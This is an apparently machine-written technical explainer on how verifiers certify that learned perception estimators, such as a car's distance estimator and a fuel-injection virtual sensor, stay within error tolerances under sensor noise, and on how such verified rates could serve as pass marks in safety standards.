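# Pass marks for the verified robustness of learned perception components in safety standards

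## What does it mean to certify that a learned estimator stays within its error bounds?

A perception component turns a machine's sensor readings into an estimate of something in the world, such as the distance to the next car or the amount of fuel an injector has delivered. Engineers can derive such a component from physics or train it from data. A learned estimator is a trained model that outputs a quantity rather than a class label. Its average error on test data is easy to measure, but safety engineers usually want assurance that ordinary sensor noise cannot push the output beyond a stated error, which is harder to establish. Programs called verifiers can sometimes prove this for a given input. Running a verifier on many inputs gives the share for which the proof succeeded. A safety standard could in principle set a pass mark for that share, but whether it should depends on what such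 a proof establishes.

The running example is a car with a small neural network that estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead from eight ranging sensors. A controller brakes or accelerates based on that estimate. Systems of this kind exist, at least in simulation. Wang, Huang and Zhu (2022), in *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding*, studied a cruise controller whose five-layer network estimates the distance from a camera image of 24 by 48 pixels.

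### The claim about one input

Write x for the eight readings at one moment, f(x) for the network's estimate and y for the true distance, which a more accurate instrument recorded at the same time. Say y is 20.0 m. Suppose each sensor may be off by up to 1%. The perturbation set B(x) then contains every combination of eight readings in which each lies within 1% of its recorded value. This is a box with infinitely many points in it, so testing can never exhaust it. The last ingredient is the tolerance τ, the largest error that the requirement permits, here 0.5 m. The property to prove is:

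for every x′ in B(x), |f(x′) − y| ≤ τ

In words, whatever the permitted noise does to the readings, the estimate stays between 19.5 m and 20.5 m.

Somebody has to choose B(x), and the proof is only as useful as that choice. In *Neural Network Virtual Sensors for Fuel Injection Quantities with Provable Performance Specifications*, Wong, Schneider and colleagues (2020) allowed 1% noise on each reading in one sensor's time series and 0.1% on a second sensor, basing both figures on noise they had observed. Actual faults can look quite different. *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (2026) lists thermal drift, occlusion and calibration errors, and notes that sensor failures are rarely as simple as added random noise or complete loss of signal. A proof that allows 1% noise covers a drifting sensor only while the drift stays within that 1%.

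The cruise controller shows how much the size of the set matters. Wang and colleagues proved it safe for changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range in each pixel. At that noise level, the distance error stayed within the safe range throughout more than 1,000 minutes of simulation with deliberately altered images. At 10/255, which the proof does not cover, about 17% of the simulations reached unsafe states.

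### Certified, refuted, undecided

A verifier receives the network, the input, the perturbation set and the tolerance. Many verifiers calculate a range that provably contains every output the network can produce over B(x). If that range runs from 19.7 m to 20.4 m, the error cannot exceed 0.4 m and the input is certified. Wong and colleagues bound their fuel sensor's error this way, using whichever end of the range is further from the true value.

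Suppose instead that the range runs from 19.4 m to 20.4 m. This does not show that the network can fail, because the calculation is conservative and the range may be wider than the real spread of outputs. Refuting the input requires a concrete x′ in B(x) for which the estimate is off by more than 0.5 m. Anyone can check such a counterexample by running the network on it. The check matters because a verifier can raise a false alarm, reporting a violation that the network does not commit, as *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes. An input with neither a proof nor a valid counterexample is undecided. The international standard on the subject, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), calls these three outcomes proof, counterexample and inconclusive result.

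A verifier is sound if it never certifies an input that can fail, and complete if, given enough time, it decides every input. In practice, time is limited. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the annual competition for these tools, in which each problem consists of a network, a property and a timeout. The same input may therefore be undecided after one minute and certified after ten. A correct answer earns 10 points, an unknown or a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150, which shows that the field considers a wrong answer much worse than no answer.

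Over n inputs, the verified rate is

verified rate = (number of certified inputs) / n

If the verifier is sound, the true proportion of inputs that satisfy the property is at least as high as the verified proportion. Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021) call the true proportion "constraint satisfaction" in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*.

### Ten inputs and four scores

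This example uses invented numbers for ten recorded inputs to the distance estimator. For each input, an engineer measures the error on the recorded readings, then the largest error over 1,000 random draws from B(x), then the largest error an adversarial search can find. The search follows the network's gradients towards the noise that increases the error most. Finally, a verifier calculates an upper limit on the error. Errors are in metres, and the tolerance is 0.5.

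| Input | No added noise | Random noise | Adversarial search | Proved limit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | up to 0.18 | up to 0.24 | up to 0.41 | up to 0.49 | certified |
| 7 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.58 | undecided |
| 8 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.63 | none needed | refuted |
| 9 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.72 | none needed | refuted |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.71 | none needed | refuted |

Ordinary test accuracy, the share of recorded inputs with an error inside the tolerance, is 90%. Only input 10 fails, and because B(x) includes the unaltered readings, that failure is enough to show that the estimator doesn't stay within the tolerance throughout B(x) for that input. Random noise also produces a failure on input 9, which lowers the score to 80%. Adversarial search finds another on input 8, which lowers it to 70%. The verified rate is 60%, because nobody has either proved that the error stays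 within the tolerance for input 7 or found a case where it doesn't. The true share is therefore either 60% or 70%, and a complete verifier with enough time would determine which.

Casadio and colleagues calculate the random-noise score by averaging over draws instead of failing an input at its first bad draw. If input 9 exceeds the tolerance in 3 of its 1,000 draws and input 10 in all of them, their measure gives 89.97%, almost the same as with no noise. In their experiments on image classifiers, the measure gave 100% for one property and above 98% for another. They considered these figures deceptively high and did not pursue them. Random draws in a space of many dimensions seldom land on the harmful combinations.

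The fuel sensor shows the same pattern in real data. For a network with ordinary training, Wong and colleagues measured a mean relative error of 6.61% on clean readings, 8.76% under random noise and 43.88% under adversarial search. Because the network had only 32 hidden units, they could also compute the exact worst case, 45.63%. A faster, more conservative method could guarantee only that the mean error would not exceed 50.09%. Random testing therefore missed nearly all of the possible increase in error, while adversarial search found most of it. These figures are averages, so they don't give a verified rate, which requires setting a tolerance and determining whether each test point is guaranteed to stay within it.

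### Correctness and stability

The property defined above compares the output with the true distance. Call this correctness. Much of the literature proves something else, namely that the output stays near the network's own estimate for the unaltered input:

for every x′ in B(x), |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ δ

This is stability, and δ is the largest change allowed. A stable estimator can still be wrong. A network that outputs 20 m regardless of its sensors is perfectly stable but useless. More realistically, a network trained on data from a badly mounted sensor might overestimate every distance by 2 m. If noise hardly moved its outputs, a verifier could certify that it was stable at every input, even though the car braked late every time. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about classifiers: if a model is "confidently wrong" at an input, the certificate guarantees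 that it stays wrong at nearby inputs. An estimator can also be correct without being stable. If noise can swing an estimate from 0.45 m too short to 0.45 m too long, the estimate stays within the 0.5 m tolerance even though it moves by 0.9 m.

Casadio and colleagues prefer stability to correctness for training, because a penalty that refers to the true value mixes accuracy with robustness, and the engineer can no longer weigh them separately. Stability is also more practical on the road, where the true value y is unavailable; Brau and colleagues observe that a proof of correctness there would require it at the moment of prediction. Neither reason applies strongly to an acceptance test on recorded inputs with measured distances, where correctness seems the natural requirement.

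For classifiers the distinction matters less. A label that is right at x and cannot change anywhere in B(x) is right everywhere in B(x), and verified accuracy, the classifier's version of the verified rate, counts exactly those inputs. Estimators lack this convenience. An output that is within 0.5 m of the truth at x, and that noise can move by up to 0.5 m, may end up a full metre off. The two errors add:

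|f(x′) − y| ≤ |f(x′) − f(x)| + |f(x) − y|

Wang and colleagues built their safety argument on this sum. They proved that noise could change the distance estimate by at most 0.0568, in the simulation's units. The network's own error was at most 0.0730 on their dataset. The total is 0.1298, below the limit of 0.14 within which they had shown the controller to be safe. But more than half of this total is the measured 0.0730, which an image outside the dataset could exceed.

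### Local and global robustness

Each proof in the ten-input example holds only around one recorded input. In *Verification of the learned model*, their guidance on safety-critical networks, Grese and Pasareanu caution that such guarantees cover only small regions around individual points. Even a verified rate of 100% on 10,000 inputs would leave the space between those regions unproved.

Global robustness removes the recorded input from the definition. Let X be the whole input domain and ε the noise limit. For a numeric output, Wang and colleagues and Fukuda and colleagues both use this condition:

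for every x and x′ in X that differ by at most ε in each reading, |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ δ

Because both x and x′ now vary, the verifier must analyze two runs of the network at once, which takes far more computation. On a network with just 64 hidden neurons, the exact methods that Wang and colleagues tried found no answer within 24 hours. Their own approximate method handled more than 5,000 neurons in under five hours, but it gave looser bounds. For networks that estimate full position and orientation from an image, *Perception with Guarantees* (2026) reports that only local robustness can be verified.

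The global condition is also a form of stability. It does not include the true distance y, because nobody knows y for every conceivable set of readings. An estimator can at least satisfy this condition. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) explains that a classifier cannot be locally robust at every point unless it is trivial, because some inputs always lie right beside a boundary between two labels. A distance estimate has no such boundary and can change smoothly from 20.0 m to 20.1 m.

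X is also hard to define. An engineer can write down the valid interval for each of eight ranging sensors. With a camera, however, limits on each pixel allow a vast number of images that no road could produce, and ISO/IEC accordingly treats meaningful input ranges as harder to define when individual features have no meaning of their own. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) found no agreed definition of "global" robustness, and some researchers apply the term to statistics gathered from many local results. A verified rate would count as global robustness under that usage, even though it summarizes local proofs.

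### Proof and approval

"Certified" has a second meaning that is older and better known outside computer science. *Conformity assessment*, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), describes certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. ISO publishes standards but does not certify anything. In aviation, the word has legal force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/1139* (2018) defines certification as recognition, after an appropriate assessment, that a product, part, person or organisation complies with the applicable requirements, with a certificate attesting to that compliance.

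"Certify" can describe what a verifier does to an input or what an authority does to a product, so it is safest to call inputs "certified" and products "approved". The distance estimator might have a verified rate of 100% without anyone having approved it, and an authority could approve a component on other evidence without any formal proof.

An assessor moves from evidence to approval by applying a rule called an acceptance criterion. NASA's *SWE-034*, a requirement for the agency's software projects, uses the term for what a system or component must satisfy before a customer or other authorised body accepts it. The parties agree on the criterion beforehand, and a test result passes if it falls within the agreed band. Such criteria often appear in a safety standard, which ISO/IEC (1990) defined as a document dealing exclusively with the safety aspects of a product, process or service. The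 international electrotechnical vocabulary, in Electropedia's *safety*, defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, so somebody must decide how much risk is acceptable.

For the distance estimator, a criterion might require the verifier to certify at least 65% of the inputs, but whether the estimator passes depends on which inputs are counted. In the ten-input example, the verifier certifies six of the ten, or 60%, which is a fail. Excluding the undecided input raises the figure to six out of nine, or 67%, which is a pass. Also excluding input 10, because its estimate was already wrong without noise, raises it to 75%. The criterion therefore has to fix the denominator before the assessment starts, along with the perturbation set, the tolerance, the verifier and its time limit.

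## How does a verifier decide whether one input passes?

Whether an input passes depends on the largest error that the network can make anywhere in the perturbation set. Adversarial search gives a lower bound on this error, because the largest error is at least as big as the error from any perturbation the search tries. Bound propagation gives an upper bound. Exact methods calculate the largest error itself, but the computation they need can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

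A network with two inputs and two neurons is small enough to work through by hand:

y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

ReLU (rectified linear unit) leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Suppose the recorded readings are 0.6 and 0.5, and each may be off by up to 0.1. Then x1 can be from 0.5 to 0.7 and x2 from 0.4 to 0.6. The true value is 0.2 and the tolerance is 0.25, so the output has to stay between −0.05 and 0.45. Without noise, each neuron outputs 0.1 and the estimate is correct. The output can never be negative, so only the upper limit of 0.45 needs checking.

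### Searching for a failure

An adversarial search starts from the recorded readings and calculates the gradient, the direction in which the output changes fastest. When both neurons are positive, the formula simplifies to y = 2x1 − 1, so the search changes only x1. Raising x1 to 0.7 gives an output of 0.4, and lowering it to 0.5 gives 0. The error is 0.2 in both cases. The search finds no failure, so the input remains undecided. With a tolerance of 0.15, the readings (0.7, 0.5) would have shown that the input fails.

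One step is rarely enough on a larger network. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the usual method, takes many small steps and moves the readings back into the perturbation set whenever a step leaves it. It can still stop at a local peak far below the true maximum. Ladner and colleagues describe a set of 60 test problems that includes counterexamples hidden where PGD is unlikely to find them. A simple tool that searches with PGD refuted none of the 60, while α,β-CROWN, the overall winner of the 2026 verification competition, refuted 45. A failed search is therefore weak evidence of safety, even with a standard method.

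### Bounding the output

Interval bound propagation carries a range of possible values through the network, one layer at a time. If a layer calculates Wx + b from inputs between l and u, the new limits are:

lower limit = W⁺l + W⁻u + b

upper limit = W⁺u + W⁻l + b

Here W⁺ keeps only the positive weights and W⁻ only the negative ones. In the example, x1 − x2 is smallest at 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 and largest at 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. The range of x1 + x2 − 1 is the same. ReLU turns both ranges into [0, 0.3], and adding them gives [0, 0.6]. Since 0.6 is above 0.45, the input remains undecided.

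The range is too wide because the two neurons cannot both reach 0.3 at once. x1 − x2 reaches 0.3 only when x2 is 0.4, and x1 + x2 − 1 only when x2 is 0.6. Interval arithmetic does not account for this constraint, and the loss of precision compounds from layer to layer. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) replaced tighter bounds with intervals inside parts of several networks to save memory. The output bounds of a two-layer network hardly changed, but those of a six-layer network changed by as much as 792.

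CROWN, a widely used form of linear bound propagation, keeps the connection. It replaces each ReLU with straight lines that lie above and below it. If a neuron's sum h can range from a negative l to a positive u, the upper line is:

ReLU(h) ≤ u/(u − l) × (h − l)

With l = −0.1 and u = 0.3, this becomes 0.75(h + 0.1). Adding the lines for the two neurons gives:

y ≤ 0.75(x1 − x2 + 0.1) + 0.75(x1 + x2 − 0.9) = 1.5x1 − 0.6

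Now x2 cancels, as it should. At x1 = 0.7 the upper limit is 0.45. The lower lines give a lower limit of 0, so CROWN's range is [0, 0.45] and the input is certified with no margin. If the tolerance had been 0.24, CROWN would have left the input undecided, although the largest error is only 0.2.

A later version, α-CROWN, adjusts the slope of each neuron's lower line to tighten the bounds. Like interval bounds, neither version can prove that an input fails.

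### Solving the problem exactly

Mixed-integer linear programming removes the looseness. It describes the network with linear equations and inequalities, plus an on-off switch δ for every neuron whose sign is uncertain. Write h for the neuron's sum and z for its output, with l and u the limits of h from bound propagation. Four inequalities then reproduce the ReLU exactly:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ h, z ≤ uδ, z ≤ h − l(1 − δ)

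Setting δ to 1 forces z to equal h, and setting it to 0 forces z to be zero. With two neurons, there are four combinations of δ values. The solver then looks for readings and δ values that push the output past a limit.

| Positive neurons | Output | Largest output in the perturbation set |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 2x1 − 1 | 0.4, at x1 = 0.7 |
| x1 − x2 only | x1 − x2 | 0.2, at (0.6, 0.4) |
| x1 + x2 − 1 only | x1 + x2 − 1 | 0.2, at (0.6, 0.6) |
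| Neither | 0 | 0 |

The exact range is [0, 0.4]. The error never exceeds 0.2, which is 0.05 below the limit, so the input is certified. The method is complete, so it can also refute an input, and it fails to decide only when it runs out of time.

That happens often on large networks, because n uncertain neurons allow up to 2ⁿ combinations. Vorobyov and Ilyushin note that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no known method avoids exponential running time in the worst case. Practical verifiers try to rule out most combinations without examining them. Branch and bound, the leading approach, starts with bounds that are quick to compute and splits the problem only where they fail, as *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) explains.

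In the example, one cut at x1 = 0.6 is enough. Above the cut, neither sum can be negative, so the output is exactly 2x1 − 1 and at most 0.4. Below it, neither sum can exceed 0.2, so even interval bounds give at most 0.4. Modern tools run thousands of such subproblems at once on a graphics processor. A verifier can also raise the lower limit and lower the upper one until they nearly meet or the answer is clear, as the hybrid method in *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) does.

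### Airbus's loads-to-stress network

*Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance* (Ducoffe, Povéda et al., 2024) combined search, bounds and exact solving on a real engineering problem. Maintenance programmes often assume that every aircraft in a fleet has had a similar flight history, and plan for the worst case. Planning for individual aircraft requires an estimate of the stress on each part, but the simulations that calculate it are too slow for routine use. Airbus trained neural networks, as research prototypes, to approximate the simulation. Each network estimates 81 stresses from 216 load values, using two hidden layers of 165 ReLU neurons each.

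The perturbation set allows each load to vary by 5% of its own value, so a load recorded as zero doesn't vary. Airbus's structural experts helped to set the two-zone tolerance. If the network's original estimate of a stress is between −10 and 10, noise may change it by up to 1. Outside that range, noise may change it by up to 5%. A test point passes only if all 81 outputs stay within their limits.

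This is a stability property, so the true stress appears nowhere in the calculation.

The team ran the three methods in sequence on 1,000 test points. They started with PGD, then ran CROWN on the points that PGD had not refuted, and then ran a mixed-integer solver on the remaining points, with a limit of 300 seconds per point. They reported results for a model trained for two epochs (passes through the training data) and another trained for 500.

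| | 2 epochs | 500 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Refuted with PGD | 442 | 448 |
| Certified with CROWN | 554 | 529 |
| Certified with exact solving | 4 | 23 |
| Undecided | 0 | 0 |
| Total time, three methods | 16.6 s | 320 s |
| Total time, exact solving alone | 267 s | 1,091 s |

The verified rates are therefore 55.8% and 55.2%. The exact solver certified every point that reached it, so PGD had already found all the failing points. A few points took most of the time. For the 500-epoch model, the last 23 points took 307 of the 320 seconds, about 13 seconds each, while CROWN took a few milliseconds per point.

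With CROWN as the only verifier, the rates would have been 55.4% and 52.9%. The gap between the two models would have grown from 0.6 to 2.5 percentage points without any change in the models. Longer training had made the network harder to bound but hardly less stable. Differences in verified rates from an incomplete verifier may therefore reflect how easily the verifier can analyse each network.

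A model trained for only two epochs also had a slightly higher stability rate than one trained for 500. The researchers assume that more training makes the estimates more accurate, but the stability rate doesn't measure accuracy. An acceptance test for this network would need a separate limit on the error between its estimates and the true stress.

The tolerance permits a change of 1 at an estimate of 10 but only 0.5 just above 10, and it doesn't return to 1 until the estimate reaches 20. This drop may be part of the reason counterexamples appeared mostly above 10. Ducoffe and colleagues suggest examining whether looser limits would be feasible.

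They also found that some outputs were much easier to push out of bounds than others. *Robustness Verification* (Ducoffe, 2024) reported a follow-up that trained separate models for five troublesome outputs, with guaranteed bounds built into the training. The rate of successful attacks fell by 5 to 10% compared with the earlier models.

### How large a network can a verifier handle?

The Airbus networks have 330 hidden neurons. Verifiers can handle much larger networks, but parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty. In the 2026 competition, according to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties set for VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Some of those properties cover changes to a single pixel, and others cover changes to the whole image. The same tool settled only 123 of 200 problems on two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each.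 Transformers contain more kinds of nonlinear operation than ReLU networks, and the benchmark's designers had removed the easy problems.

Learned estimators were among the simpler cases. Collins Aerospace supplied networks with 60,000 to 262,000 parameters that estimate the remaining life of aircraft equipment from sensor data. Seven tools decided all 62 problems, proving 45 and refuting 17.

Verifiers can still run out of time on networks of moderate size. One competition organiser ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 problems from six image classifiers that he had trained to be easy to verify. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem, it left 5% of all the problems undecided, and 14% of those from the worst classifier.

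The shape of the perturbation set also affects what a verifier can feasibly check. *FocusBranch* (2026) deals with noise that may affect only a limited number of input values, which resembles the failure of a few sensors more closely than slight noise on all of them. The verifier has to consider every choice of affected values, and the largest networks in the evaluation have thousands of neurons.

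Memory is another limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested a network whose single hidden layer had 262,144 neurons. Its weights took about 4 gigabytes, but calculating CROWN bounds for a batch of inputs took nearly 27 gigabytes. Splitting the work across two processors halved the memory each needed. In branch and bound, however, the adjustable slopes stored for each neuron used the most memory, and splitting the weights does not reduce it.

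A cruder method, based on a Lipschitz constant, scales to much larger networks. If a network has a Lipschitz constant L, moving the input by a distance r moves the output by at most L × r. Multiplying the constants of the separate layers gives a valid L for the whole network. In the hand-worked example, each layer has a constant of √2, so L is 2. The farthest corner of the perturbation set is about 0.141 from the recorded readings, so the output can change by at most 0.283. That is more than the tolerance of 0.25, so the input stays undecided. But the check takes only milliseconds, and Murray (2026) notes in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that recent work has applied it to classifiers with billions of parameters. On ordinary networks L is usually too large to be useful, so engineers tend to train the network to keep L small.

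### Certificates based on sampling

Randomised smoothing requires no analysis of the network's interior, so it suits networks that are too large for exact methods. It replaces the network f with a smoothed estimator g, which averages f over random noise added to the input:

g(x) = E[f(x + η)], where η is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ

*Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (2026) defines the smoothed model in this way. The guarantee holds because shifting the input by a distance that is small compared with σ leaves the cloud of noisy inputs largely the same, so the average output cannot change much. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) uses statistics such as the mean and variance of the noisy outputs to calculate a radius R. This radius also certifies stability, since no perturbation shorter than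 R can move the smoothed output more than a set distance from its value at the recorded input.

*Certifiably Robust Image Watermark* (2024) describes another version, which takes the median of the noisy outputs instead of the average. For any perturbation no longer than R, the smoothed output stays between two percentiles of the noisy outputs at the recorded input, Φ(−R/σ) and Φ(R/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When R is half of σ, these are roughly the 31st and 69th percentiles. If those percentiles are 19.8 m and 20.3 m for a distance estimator, no perturbation within R can push the median outside that range.

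Nobody can calculate the average or percentiles of a large network's output exactly, so engineers estimate them by running the network on many noisy copies of the input. The certificate therefore holds with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%. The remaining 0.1% is the chance that the sample was misleading, not the chance that harmful noise occurs, because the certificate covers the worst perturbation within R.

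A safety standard would have to account for two practical differences from a deterministic proof. The certificate applies to the smoothed network g, so the product has to run g, which means evaluating the original network many times for each input. The certified radius R also limits the total length of the perturbation, whereas sensor specifications usually limit the error in each reading separately. To cover every combination of errors up to e in each of d readings, R must be at least e√d, which is 2.8e for eight ranging sensors and 34e for a greyscale image of 24 by 48 pixels. Certifying a radius that large may require so much smoothing noise that the estimates become inaccurate.

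*Data-Driven Assessment of Deep Neural Networks with Random Input Uncertainty* (Anderson and Sojoudi, 2020) offers a different guarantee. The method assumes that the noise follows a known probability distribution, draws samples from it, and fits a region around the resulting outputs. With enough samples, an engineer can be highly confident that the region contains all but a small proportion of future outputs. As a simple example, if the outputs for 1,375 independent noise samples all stay within tolerance, an engineer can be 99.9999% confident that fewer than 1% of such samples would push the output outside it. The method works for a network of any size or structure.

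Anderson and Sojoudi argue that random noise is often a more realistic model than the worst case. That seems reasonable for ordinary sensor noise, if the assumed distribution is right. But up to 1% of noise draws may still fail, and the guarantee does not identify which ones. An input that passes such a test is not certified in the sense used for the verified rate, so a standard that accepted both kinds of evidence would need to count them separately.

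### How a certificate can be wrong

CROWN certified the hand-worked input because the limit it calculated, 0.45, was no greater than the permitted 0.45. A computer stores numbers with limited precision, so a rounding error in the last digit could reverse that verdict. Most verifiers also analyze an ideal network that calculates with exact real numbers, while the network in the product rounds after almost every operation. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) showed that this difference can invalidate guarantees from verifiers, including CROWN.

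Murray examined how much rounding errors matter, using a certifier that has a formally verified design and calculates exactly. For three ordinary image classifiers, false certificates occurred only for perturbations of about two millionths or less. A search through the test images found none at the perturbation sizes researchers normally use. Murray did find false certificates after altering the networks to magnify rounding errors. The altered digit classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier approved 9,549 of its 10,000 test images, but at least 24 of those certificates were false. For two other altered classifiers, at least 2.5% and 7.9% of the certificates were false.

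*Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports false certificates for unaltered test images. Its results probably differ from Murray's because its search used each image's own certified radius, which leaves the certifier no margin, whereas Murray used one fixed radius that most images passed comfortably. Rounding is therefore a minor concern for an honestly trained network with some margin, but a serious one when results are at the limit or the assessor has reason to distrust the network's supplier.

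A verifier can allow for rounding by widening its bounds slightly. Murray's method calculates an upper limit on how far the rounded outputs can differ from the ideal ones over the whole perturbation set, and adds that amount to the requirement. A proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs line by line, has confirmed the theory but not the software that implements it. The method rejected every certificate that the search had shown to be false, and it reduced verified accuracy only slightly on most of the networks.

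Besides precision, the order in which a real network adds numbers can make it differ from an ideal one. In standard double-precision arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ equals 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 equals 1. Graphics processors may add numbers in a different order from one run to the next. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks whose behaviour depended on such features of the hardware and software. Every verifier they tested failed to bound what these networks did once deployed. Using exact arithmetic in the verifier doesn't help, because it doesn't change how the product does the calculation. They suggest fixed-point arithmetic, in which rounding errors have a known limit, as a possible remedy.

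Compression creates a larger gap. Engineers often quantise a network to fit it into a small processor, storing its weights with fewer digits. Suppose this changes the constant 1 in the hand-worked network to 0.9. The estimate at the recorded readings becomes 0.3, an error of 0.1, so the network would still pass an ordinary test. But at (0.7, 0.5) the output is now 0.5, above the limit of 0.45, and the original certificate no longer applies. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* cites earlier work showing that verifiers designed for floating-point networks don't necessarily work for quantised ones. Verifying the compressed network itself, with a tool that models its integer arithmetic, would solve this and also avoid the floating-point problem.

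Verifiers also contain bugs. In the main track of the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues recorded wrong results or missing counterexamples for eight of the thirteen tools, from one case for α,β-CROWN to 955 for Agate, a new tool. Not all of these are false certificates. Agate's developer attributes part of its poor result to a late bug that spoiled its counterexamples. Exact solvers can fail too. Szász and colleagues cite work in which numerical problems in a mixed-integer solver caused the verifier built on it to give wrong results.

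Some errors may have gone unnoticed, because nobody knows the right answer to most competition problems. The tool Act reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. The problems' designers had removed most inputs with known counterexamples, so the results can hardly be used to check whether the extra proofs are correct. Another tool, SobolBox, can report a property as proved from sampling, and its developer calls those results unsound.

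Before trusting a verifier's results on a product, an assessor could test it on problems with known answers. One such set in the competition has 100 logic puzzles rewritten as networks, half with a counterexample and half without. A deliberately simple verifier built from standard components received 14 penalties on this set.

Checkable proofs would give stronger assurance. A refutation comes with a counterexample as evidence. Checking a counterexample requires care near the limit, and the 2026 rules specify the software version used for the check and treat violations that hold only to within 0.0001 as a separate category. A certificate usually comes with no such evidence, but a verifier could record how it split the problem and which bounds settled each part. A much smaller program could then check the record. For the hand-worked network, the record would contain the cut at x1 = 0.6 and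 one inequality for each side. Ladner and colleagues describe mandatory proofs of this kind as a longer-term goal for the competition. Such a proof would remove the need to trust the verifier, but it would still apply only to the network and arithmetic it describes.

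## What has been certified for learned sensors and camera-based estimators?

Few teams have run verifiers on estimators built for real equipment, and they don't all report the same quantity. Some report a guaranteed average error, others report the share of test images that a verifier certified, and one reports a single error limit for a whole range of camera positions. Only the share of images is a verified rate, so the other figures need converting before anyone can compare them with a pass mark.

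### The fuel-injection sensor

The fuel sensor from 2020, a project of Bosch and Carnegie Mellon University, is an early example. It estimates how much fuel an injector delivered during a short interval, using a time series from one sensor and a single reading from a second sensor that barely changes in that time. The network had to fit on an engine controller, which is why Wong and colleagues kept it to 32 hidden neurons. They trained it on 20,000 data points and tested it on 1,000. Their measure was the mean relative error:

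MRE = (1/n) × Σ |f(xᵢ) − yᵢ| / |yᵢ|

For the guaranteed figures, the largest error in the perturbation set takes the place of |f(xᵢ) − yᵢ|.

The team trained one network in the usual way, to minimise the squared error on the recorded readings. They trained another to minimise a guaranteed limit on the squared error under noise. If bound propagation shows that the output must lie between l and u, that limit is:

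max((l − y)², (u − y)²)

The limits l and u depend on the network's weights, so training can adjust the weights to bring them closer to the true value.

| Mean relative error | Standard training | Robust training |
|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 6.61% | 10.78% |
| Random noise | 8.76% | 10.89% |
| Adversarial search | 43.88% | 16.40% |
| Exact worst case | 45.63% | 16.51% |
| Faster, looser bound | 50.09% | 16.84% |

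Robust training cut the worst-case error by almost two thirds but made the ordinary error about 60% larger. An engineer who saw only the first two rows of the table would choose the standard network. The team also tried a less demanding remedy, adding random noise to the training data, which left the exact worst-case error at 35.07%.

Robust training also tightened the looser bound, which was 4.5 percentage points above the exact worst case for the standard network but only 0.3 points above it for the robust one. Exact solving took 15 to 20 minutes for all 1,000 test points, or about a second each, so an assessor could require exact results at this size.

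The results differ greatly between small and large fuel quantities, which the averages do not show. Each cell in the next table gives the mean error without noise, followed by the exact worst case.

| Fuel quantity (fraction of maximum) | Standard | Robust | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 15.96% / 125.43% | 19.79% / 34.52% | 14.33% / 107.48% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 8.17% / 48.39% | 11.45% / 17.12% | 7.31% / 37.16% |
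| 0.4 to 0.6 | 4.52% / 28.89% | 9.50% / 13.46% | 5.71% / 20.91% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 2.87% / 19.82% | 7.32% / 10.41% | 3.24% / 11.97% |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 2.53% / 15.14% | 6.76% / 9.05% | 2.78% / 9.03% |
| All | 6.61% / 45.63% | 10.78% / 16.51% | 6.53% / 35.55% |

Part of the pattern arises because relative error is the absolute error divided by the true quantity. For the same absolute error, the relative error is five times as large at 0.1 as at 0.5. A requirement based on relative error alone would be hardest to meet for the smallest injections, whether or not they matter most to the engine.

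Small quantities usually matter less in this application, so Wong and colleagues trained the targeted network on a weighted sum, with 80% of the weight on the ordinary error over all the data and 20% on the guaranteed error for quantities above 0.6. This network was about as accurate as the standard one, and its worst-case error in the upper two ranges was close to the robust network's. For the smallest quantities, its worst-case error was still above 100%.

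The team describes the targeted network as having a guaranteed error of "at most 10.69%" for quantities from 0.6 to 1.0, compared with 17.78% for standard training. This figure must be an average over that range, because the points between 0.6 and 0.8 alone average 11.97%. A specification could not use 10.69% as a guaranteed limit for each reading, because nobody has proved that limit.

### From an average to a proportion

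A guaranteed mean does put some limit on how many points can fail. By Markov's inequality, if a quantity is never negative and has mean m, the share of cases in which it reaches t or more is at most m/t. For the robust fuel sensor and a tolerance of 50%, this gives:

16.51 / 50 = 33.0%

At most 330 of the 1,000 test points can have a worst-case error of 50% or more, so at least 670 would pass. All 1,000 could pass, because the mean would be the same if every point had a worst-case error of exactly 16.51%. The guaranteed minimum drops to 175 points with a tolerance of 20%, and to zero with a tolerance of 10%. For the standard network, only 88 points are guaranteed to pass even with the 50% tolerance.

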